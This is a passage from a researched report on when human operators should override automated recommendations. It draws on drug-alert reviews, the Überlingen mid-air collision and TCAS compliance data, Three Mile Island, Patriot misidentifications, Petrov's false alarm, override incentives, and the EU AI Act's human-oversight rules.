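Follow-up of doctors' treatment decisions gave an apparently similar result, which the researchers later heavily qualified. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) examined about 113,000 US veterans newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The blood thinner warfarin prevents strokes in these patients but can cause dangerous bleeding. Guidelines recommend basing treatment on a score called CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for a previous stroke. Doctors who mentioned the score in their notes still departed from the guidelines in more than 40% of cases.

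The researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much each patient would benefit from warfarin, and judged most of these departures unjustified. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A rule that used all their evidence on benefits would have prevented 22% more. These figures depend on the trial results applying to the veterans, and on doctors not responding to differences in treatment effects that the tr
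 data could not predict.

*Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, shows that the patients who stood to gain most from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding without it. The trials could not establish whether the drug caused more extra bleeds in these patients, partly because they had enrolled people with a lower average risk of bleeding than the veterans (2.7% compared with 5.0%).

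Suppose warfarin prevents six strokes per 100 frail patients and three per 100 healthier ones. If it causes two extra bleeds per 100 in both groups, doctors should treat the frail patients first. But if it causes four extra bleeds per 100 frail patients and only one per 100 healthier patients, it prevents 1.5 strokes per bleed in the frail group and three in the healthier group. A doctor who withholds warfarin from a frail patient against the guideline would be making a mistake in the first case but could be right in the second.

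Abaluck and colleagues tested two assumptions about the extra bleeding the drug causes. If it was unrelated to a patient's benefit from the drug, no doctors did better than strict use of CHADS2. If it was proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding, more than 90% of doctors did better, and following the guideline strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random. The doctors seemed to weigh the risk of bleeding, which CHADS2 does not tell them how to do. Whether their overrides were mostly mistakes depends on how the extra bleeding varies between patients, which nobody has measured well.

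### Expert review of drug alerts

These studies compare groups, so they cannot identify which individual overrides were mistakes. Reviewers of hospital drug alerts try to identify them by reading patients' records. Prescribing software shows an alert when an order seems dangerous, for example because of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

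*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units. Two independent reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. There were 16.5 cases of actual or potential drug harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference. These rates imply about 74 cases after roughly 450 inappropriate overrides and 55 after roughly 2,000 appropriate ones, so more than two in five cases followed an override that the reviewers had judged appropriate.

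The sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes potential harm. A reviewer is likely to call an override inappropriate if she thinks it could hurt the patient, so some link between inappropriateness and potential harm is almost guaranteed. The comparison also does not show how many patients would have avoided harm if the doctor had followed the alert.

The figure of 81.6% also does not show that the doctors were good at judging alerts. If about four in five alerts were unnecessary, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would also be right about four times in five. To measure skill, researchers also need to review the alerts that doctors accepted, because a skilled doctor would accept a much larger share of the valid alerts than of the unnecessary ones.

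Other reviews found fewer appropriate overrides. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital. An earlier study of Boston-area outpatients, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, covered more than 157,000 alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug interaction warnings in primary care, and its reviewers sampled overrides only from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often.

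| Setting | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients (Fierce Healthcare) | 52% | 53% |
| Hospital inpatients (Nanji and colleagues) | 73% | about 60% |
| Primary care, drug interactions (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 60% | 68% |
| Intensive care (Wong and colleagues) | overridden alerts only | 82% |

The order of the rows does not show that frequent overriding is safer, because the hospitals used different alerts and the reviewers may have applied different standards. But the reviewers judged that even the primary-care clinicians who overrode most often were right about two-thirds of the time, so a high override rate is poor evidence of carelessness.

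Approval rates also varied widely between types of alert. According to Becker's Hospital Review, reviewers in the inpatient study approved only 2.2% of overrides of alerts about drugs unsuitable for patients with kidney problems, and 26.4% of those about drugs unsuitable for a patient's age. A hospital that looked only at the average approval rate of about 60% might remove alerts of every type, including some that its doctors most needed to follow.

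### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is one explanation for such mistakes. A doctor who learns that dismissing unnecessary warnings rarely does harm may stop considering each warning, including the important ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes this as a shift from analytical to quick, habitual thinking. The review cites a British hospital study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and had higher override rates than those who received fewer than ten. The study does not prove that the alerts caused the difference, because it relied partly on the nurses' own reports and busier shifts may also have had more alerts.

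*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a large academic hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant and only about four were important. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the remaining ones more readily. If the new system kept all four important alerts, they would make up about a third of the remaining 12, compared with 8% before, even if the software had become no better at finding dangerous orders.

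A high override rate does not establish alert fatigue, because staff also override alerts that are duplicates, concern known exceptions or appear at the wrong moment (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, 2026). Better evidence would be that a doctor becomes less likely to accept important alerts as the number of unimportant ones rises. Doctors may override the kidney alerts because of fatigue or because they think the recommended doses are too cautious. Reducing the number of alerts would help only with fatigue.

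### Using AI to filter alerts

Hospitals have begun using machine learning to decide which alerts to show. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes how Sheba Medical Center in Israel used MedAware, a commercial system. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

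The last figure seems more likely to be the share of alerts that led to a change than the total number of changes. If so, the total fell by about 90% because there were so few alerts. The lost changes may have been unimportant, but some could have protected patients. If the figure is instead the total, MedAware corrected far more prescriptions with far fewer interruptions.

A separate study of MedAware at two academic medical centres in Boston suggests that the system does more than remove alerts. The existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers checked a random sample of the alerts against patients' records and considered about 80% clinically valid. These findings do not show how many dangerous orders the system missed or how many patients avoided harm.

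Some filters are instead trained on doctors' responses to past alerts, and hide the kinds that doctors usually dismiss. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that this may perpetuate poor decisions. For example, if doctors often dismiss the kidney alerts and are nearly always wrong to do so, a filter trained on their responses would hide warnings they should have followed. The 2026 review of alert fatigue reports that single-site studies have shown such filters to be feasible.

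A safer method is to look for evidence that a particular alert is wrong. Many patients have a penicillin allergy on record but have since taken a related drug without a reaction, and software can search their notes for this. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes a prototype, HELIOT, that combines notes about past reactions with data on each drug's ingredients. HELIOT identified true allergy risks better than conventional rules, but its developers tested it on synthetic patients.

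Filtering also makes follow-up harder, because when software hides an alert, the doctor makes no decision about it for the hospital to review. If the order was dangerous, the result is an omission error. A hospital that reviewed only overrides would see its results improve as the filter hid more alerts, even if patients were no safer. To find the filter's mistakes, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the alerts it had hidden.

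## Accident investigations: automated advice rejected and obeyed

Accident investigators can often reconstruct a decision second by second and learn what the operator knew at the time. One of the best-documented cases is the mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. One crew obeyed an automated instruction and the other did not, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

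### How the collision-avoidance system works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and projects each path forward in a straight line. If two aircraft are likely to pass too close, the pilots first hear "traffic, traffic", a warning to look out. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre such as "climb, climb".

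TCAS chooses a direction by comparing a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks whichever leaves the larger vertical gap when the aircraft are closest. It then selects the gentlest instruction in that direction that still gives the required gap, which is 400 feet in an example by Katz and colleagues.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate over a data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Each crew hears only its own instruction. The pilots still fly the aircraft, so they can override the instruction.

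### Two instructions in the same cockpit

A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
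|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
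| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after the TCAS advisory sounded, a copilot on the Tupolev who had no official duties on that flight pointed out that it was an instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls then pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed it forward again just after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The copilot objected again when TCAS issued an advisory to climb faster. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS should take priority.

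The crew had some reason to trust the controller. He had mentioned crossing traffic, so he seemed to know about the danger, and they had begun to obey him before TCAS told them to do the opposite. But he did not know that the Boeing was descending too, and he told them it was to their right when it was on their left.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also found deeper causes in the rules and in the management of the Zurich control centre. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory. The override was therefore less the crew's own choice than it first appears.

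All the Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course within the previous two years, but none had practised complete flight scenarios in a simulator. Managers in Zurich had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through.

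### Why rejecting one of a pair of instructions is dangerous

In most decisions discussed so far, the value of an override depends on the case the operator is handling. At Überlingen it also depended on what the other crew was doing. The next table gives rough estimates of the vertical gap between the aircraft if the crews had acted differently. It assumes their horizontal paths stayed the same and that a crew that obeyed the automated advice waited five seconds, then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute.

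| | Boeing descends, as advised | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as advised** | about 1,500 feet | about 700 feet |
| **Tupolev descends instead** | collision | about 1,100 feet |

If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the controller's late instruction would probably have prevented the collision, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS advice was worse than no advice in this case because one crew followed it and the other rejected it.

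Here the system had the more important private information, because TCAS had coordinated the two manoeuvres and neither the Tupolev's crew nor the controller knew what the Boeing's crew had been told. BFU noted that the Tupolev's crew decided to keep descending without taking into account the complementary instruction that the other aircraft had very likely received.

The Boeing's crew followed advice that was correct when it was issued, but following it became fatal once the Tupolev's crew mistakenly overrode their own advice and descended. A hospital could face a similar problem if software planned the use of scarce beds or operating theatres for several patients together. A doctor who changed one patient's assignment might create a conflict that she could not see from that patient's record.

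### Changes to the rules and the software

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots obey resolution advisories even when a controller tells them to do something else. In 2004 it added that they should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Both recommendations allowed a pilot to refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. *Resolution advisories* (2025), the current guidance from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, likewise tells pilots to obey at once, even if air traffic control says otherwise.

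Engineers also changed the TCAS software, because it had responded badly when the Tupolev's crew rejected its advice. As both aircraft descended, the system advised the Boeing's crew to descend faster when it could have advised them to climb. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots by Europe's air traffic organisation, explains that the older version did not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a near-collision between two Japanese airliners in 2001.

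EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) gives a mid-2002 estimate that about once every 213,000 flight hours in European airspace, or 4.7 times per million, an aircraft would receive a late reversal because the other one was manoeuvring against its own advisory. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which had helped to test the software, engineers proposed a correction in 2004.

The FAA, the US regulator, says version 7.1 improved reversals in such "vertical chase" situations. This protects an obedient crew from someone else's override. Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", to make clear that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent. The new wording should prevent some accidental overrides by crews who misunderstand the instruction.

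ACAS X, a newer family of systems, is designed to reduce unnecessary alerts, which have become more common as traffic has grown. TCAS relies on many hand-written rules and a single estimate of each aircraft's position. ACAS X accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are and what they will do, and follows a policy its designers calculated to balance the risk of collision against needless alerts. International standards for the version intended for large airliners took effect in November 2022, under ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. Fewer needless alerts could make pilots more willing to obey the remaining ones, as reducing drug alerts seems to have done in hospitals.

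On 29 January 2025, a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, does not issue resolution advisories (instructions to climb or descend) so close to the ground. The pilots heard only "traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before impact, so they had no recommended manoeuvre to accept or reject. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* later collected pilots' opinions on changing how ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, alerts crews at low altitude.

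### How often pilots follow the advisories

The most detailed recent figures on compliance come from EUROCONTROL. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

The result depends heavily on how compliance is defined. Under the stricter method, a pilot counted as following an advisory only if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. By that standard, pilots followed 38% of advisories and flew opposite to 34%. But an aircraft that is climbing fast when it receives a TCAS advisory to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, even if the pilot has begun to respond. Even a textbook response can fail this test, because a pilot in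 level flight who reacts in five seconds needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the standard rate of descent.

The second method allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. By this measure, full compliance was 55% and opposite responses were only 1%. These are averages, and the rates differ greatly between types of advisory. The percentages below are calculated from this method's counts.

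| Response after eight seconds | "Climb" or "descend" (270 advisories) | "Level off" (759 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | under 1% |
| More than required | 3% | 5% |

Pilots complied least with TCAS advisories to leave level flight, like those issued at Überlingen. Of 38 aircraft flying level when they received a "climb" or "descend" advisory, only two fully followed it within eight seconds, and 24 showed no clear response. Across all "climb" and "descend" advisories, compliance improved little over the next four seconds, because most pilots still under an advisory kept doing what they had been doing.

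Rejecting an advisory may well have reduced safety. Michalski and Drozdowski measured the vertical gap in close encounters where TCAS had issued a single "climb" or "descend" advisory. The gap averaged about 460 feet for the seven aircraft that followed it, 280 feet for the 26 with no clear response and 100 feet for the two that did the opposite. These groups are small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

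The study also cannot distinguish mistaken overrides from corrective ones, because radar does not record why a pilot failed to comply. A pilot who saw the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely looks the same on radar as one who froze. Compliance was poor even at high altitude, although many people in aviation believe that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see. Lack of practice may partly explain the poor compliance. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots who had been involved in an event where someone did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

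In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory. A crew that refused it could lose the protection of TCAS, but the refusal could not contradict an instruction to the other crew, as it did at Überlingen. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study updated in 2025, suggests using data recorded on board to determine which method is better. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to include indicators based on the second method in its data service for airlines in 2025.

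### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode an automatic action rather than a recommendation. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Within a few more minutes, the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the others. The core eventually overheated and about half of it melted.

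The operators saw two misleading indications. A light on the control panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. They also saw a high and rising water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. This normally meant that the system had plenty of water, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. But steam forming elsewhere in the system was forcing water into the tank while the reactor itself was running short.

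A commission appointed by President Carter concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It blamed the operators, but also their training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Cutting back the pumps made sense given what the operators believed about the valve and the water level. The automatic system had not diagnosed the leak either, but it responded to low pressure, which happened to be a better guide than the water level.

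Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made nearly the same mistake in September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, before there was serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

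### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

Crews of Patriot air-defence batteries accepted wrong computer classifications during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a US battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

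The crew that fired on the Tornado believed it was a missile heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They checked for an electronic identification signal and found none. A British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information to check the classification against.

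The board said the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had covered false alarms too little. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This resembles the automation bias in the flight simulators, but the Patriot crew had less opportunity to check than the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning.

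The task force also pointed out how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer had wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile and recognised all nine real missiles, about four of its 13 missile classifications, nearly a third, would have been wrong. A crew could not have learned this from the computer's overall accuracy, which would have been 99.99%.

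### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, who would have advised the Soviet leadership on whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

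Petrov explained his reasons to the *Washington Post* in 1999. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which could do little damage compared with a full attack. He also described a gut feeling. In other interviews, he said that he considered the warning system unfinished and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He admitted he had never been certain.

The first reason was private information because the computers did not use it. They looked for signs of launches and did not assess whether an attack of that size made strategic sense. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence at first, because missiles would not have come into the radars' view for several more minutes.

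The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. The Soviet Union published no investigation, so historians rely largely on Petrov's recollections, which he gave years after learning he had been right. It is also unclear how much his decision did to prevent a war, since his superiors could have waited for the radar themselves. But his override corrected an error, and he made it under much greater pressure than most operators face.

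### The refusals that nobody investigates

Accident reports overrepresent choices that ended badly. Katz and colleagues estimate that mid-air collisions involving jet airliners currently occur about once per 650 million flight hours. In nine million hours of European flying, Michalski and Drozdowski found about 100 aircraft that either did not clearly respond to an advisory within eight seconds or moved against it. An investigator who studied only collisions would learn about crews like the Tupolev's but miss those who refused an advisory and landed safely.

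Counting accidents after overrides and accidents after obedience does not show which choice is safer. If there were one crash among 1,000 rejected advisories and one among 100,000 followed advisories, the accident files would contain one example of each, although rejection was 100 times as dangerous. A famous success like Petrov's also cannot establish how often officers in his position would be right to distrust a warning.

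Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge each choice. The British board concluded that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the Patriot crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. That finding is useful to people who design firing procedures, but the crew could not have known it, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. If five missiles had really been on their way in 1983, historians would probably describe Petrov's reasoning about the size of the attack as a disastrous rationalisation.

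Investigators can limit this problem by reconstructing who knew what at each moment. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) begins with a more detailed timeline built from the separate viewpoints of the two crews and the controller. With such a timeline, investigators can ask whether another trained crew, with the same information and the same few seconds, would have acted differently. To answer with any confidence, they would have to put other crews through the same situation in a simulator.

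## Incentives, laws and designs that govern overriding

A manager who judges an employee's decision usually knows how it turned out. Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, with Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin, studied how managers treat people who override an algorithm. *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, a ResponseSource press release about the research, describes a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers received a model's recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. In some cases the managers could see all the recommendations, and in others they could see just one or none.

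Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who had rejected the advice, even when those people's own knowledge had led to a better decision and outcome. The researchers conclude that fear of this penalty makes people follow advice they think is wrong. The press release doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the penalty, so it is evidence that managers punish good overrides, but not of how severely. Some managers may also have thought that a good result was luck, since a manager who doesn't know what an employee knew can easily mistake a well-founded override for a reckless one.

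### How a penalty changes the decision

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments and believes the recommended one is wrong. Let s be the chance that she is right. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, she should override when s is above 50%. Now suppose her manager penalises every override, right or wrong, and call the penalty K, measured as a multiple of what an ordinary mistake costs her. She will override only if s is above

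(1 + K) / 2.

If K is 0.5, she must be at least 75% sure to override. If K is 1 or more, she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain, because K applies even to correct overrides. The penalty D in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is less extreme because it applies only when the operator rejects the advice and is wrong. It raises the threshold to (1 + D) / (2 + D), which is 60% when D is 0.5 and always below 100%.

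Suppose the doctor disagrees with 30 recommendations in a year. She has a 55% chance of being right on each of ten, 65% on each of another ten and 90% on each of the last ten. With no penalty she overrides all 30 and can expect to be right 21 times and wrong nine times, a net gain of 12 good decisions. With K at 0.5 she overrides only the last ten and can expect to be right nine times and wrong once, a net gain of eight. The penalty raises the share of her overrides that are right from 70% to 90%, so a hospital that tracked only this share would think it had improved her decisions.

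A penalty for overriding can help if operators overrate their judgement, as many of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done. But it also discourages judges whose overrides are good. Judges may be particularly sensitive to blame when they release someone, and Albright suggests that Kentucky's recommendations of leniency worked by shielding them from blame.

Reputation can also push people towards overriding. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers whose choices reveal something about their ability. Low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes override it. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital are skilled and rightly override one recommendation in five, and the rest never override. A manager who sees a doctor override the algorithm then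 knows that she is skilled, but if the manager sees her follow it, the chance that she is skilled falls from 50% to 44%. An unskilled doctor can therefore look better by rejecting good advice. The temptation to do so is probably strongest where managers see the override but seldom learn the result.

### Paying for better overrides

Bonuses can also distort overrides. Suppose a hospital pays a doctor one unit for every correct decision and an extra unit if the correct decision was an override. If s is the probability she assigns to an override being correct, her expected pay is 2s for overriding and 1 − s for following the advice, so she does best by overriding whenever s is above one third. When s is between one third and one half, the bonus encourages her to override advice that she believes is probably right. Paying the same amount for every correct decision avoids this, but the hospital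 must be able to find out which decisions were correct.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies misaligned incentives as one cause of over-reliance on AI. An organisation's performance targets, rewards and accountability rules may change how much its staff rely on AI advice, even if nobody intended them to.

The right to override may also affect how people learn. Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong gave 161 participants online tasks that simulated work with AI. According to the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024), people who could overrule the AI early on became more motivated and better able to understand complex tasks, especially if they also had incentive pay. An organisation might therefore accept some mistaken overrides from trainees to help them learn. In a hospital, however, those mistakes could harm patients, so it would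 be safer for trainees to practise on simulated cases.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in medicine and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

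Organisations that use the systems have separate duties, which Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe for hospitals in *The EU AI Act*. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a European study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

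Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assisting judges, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. Guidance from before the amendment, including the paper by Dennstädt and colleagues, gives the old deadline.

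A doctor can have every power in Article 14 and still override the wrong recommendations. Training people about automation bias seems to help somewhat. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that such training reduced commission errors in simulated flights, but not omission errors. So training may help operators reject bad instructions without helping them notice what the system missed.

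### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could reject an algorithm's advice, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these approaches assume people can tell good advice from bad, which they mostly cannot. In experiments and field studies, people follow bad advice and reject good advice, so a right to override does not reliably protect anyone from a faulty algorithm.

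He also argues that oversight policies can do harm, because a promise of human control makes it easier to adopt a system that officials might otherwise consider too dangerous. If the system then fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

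Suppose a hospital buys treatment software that often gives bad advice for patients with kidney disease. The hospital tells doctors that they have the final say but gives them two minutes per patient. A doctor may be blamed for harming a patient if she follows the advice, and she may lose part of her bonus if she rejects it, as in the Frankfurt and Berlin experiment. Neither penalty falls on whoever bought the software. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients and found that such software can shift responsibility in clinical practice. They list shared responsibility and how to handle disagreement with the AI among the open questions.

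Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Green's proposal would require an agency to find out whether its own staff can oversee an algorithm. The evidence since 2022 supports this requirement better than it supports a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. In the Colorado trial, child-protection staff used their tool without simply following its ranking, and their results improved. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm. An agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well.

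### Reasons to keep the power to override

People affected by a decision may need someone who can change it. In many cases of fully automated decision-making, the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If an algorithm wrongly treats a defendant as someone with the same name who has missed court several times, a hearing is of little use to him unless the official can reverse the result.

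An override after such a challenge also differs from most overrides in the accuracy studies, because the affected person has supplied new information and argued that it is relevant. Poor results from routine overrides are therefore weak evidence against appeals. But an appeal can come too late. For example, a defendant might lose his job during a week in jail.

Rare cases and software faults are another reason to allow overrides. Staff in Allegheny County could still look up a family's history when the software wrongly read it as zero. If the county had required them to follow the displayed score, they could not have used what they found. Someone also needs the power to stop a system that is failing for everyone, which is separate from the power to reject individual recommendations. A hospital could restrict routine overrides and still let any doctor report a fault and have the software suspended.

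In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several jobs a person might have in an automated process. Besides correcting errors, she may give reasons for a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, slow the process down or be accountable for the result. Someone who is bad at spotting errors may still do one of the other jobs well. Crootof and her co-authors argue that lawmakers should decide which job they want done and give the person what she needs to do it. Holding her accountable is hardest to defend when she has neither the time nor the information to make a real choice, since she is then in the position Elish describes.

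In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux takes a position between Green's scepticism and ordinary oversight rules. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argues for institutions that check the overseers too. His suggestions include collective decisions and a duty to justify them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

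Hospitals can ask doctors to record a judgement before the software reveals its recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways to make people think before they accept AI advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Doctors who commit to an answer first may also become reluctant to change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Both h and f in the break-even formula therefore rose, and a rise in both is less likely to bring a net benefit when the AI is more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians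 who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those who gave their own first.

Asking clinicians for an initial answer before they see the algorithm's advice also lets a hospital check whether the advice changed their decisions. The hospital could do this in a random tenth of cases to avoid slowing down every decision.

### Reasons and second reviewers

Many agencies make staff write down a reason for an override or get a supervisor's approval. US federal probation officers had to do both, but their discretionary overrides still made risk levels less accurate, and many of their reasons concerned facts already in the score. A written reason helps only if somebody checks whether it is sound. A reviewer could start by checking whether the algorithm had already counted the fact behind it.

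Requiring people to give a reason when they override the advice, but not when they follow it, works like a small penalty for overriding. In Allegheny County, having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged staff from rejecting wrong flags. An agency can make the burden more equal by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the advice.

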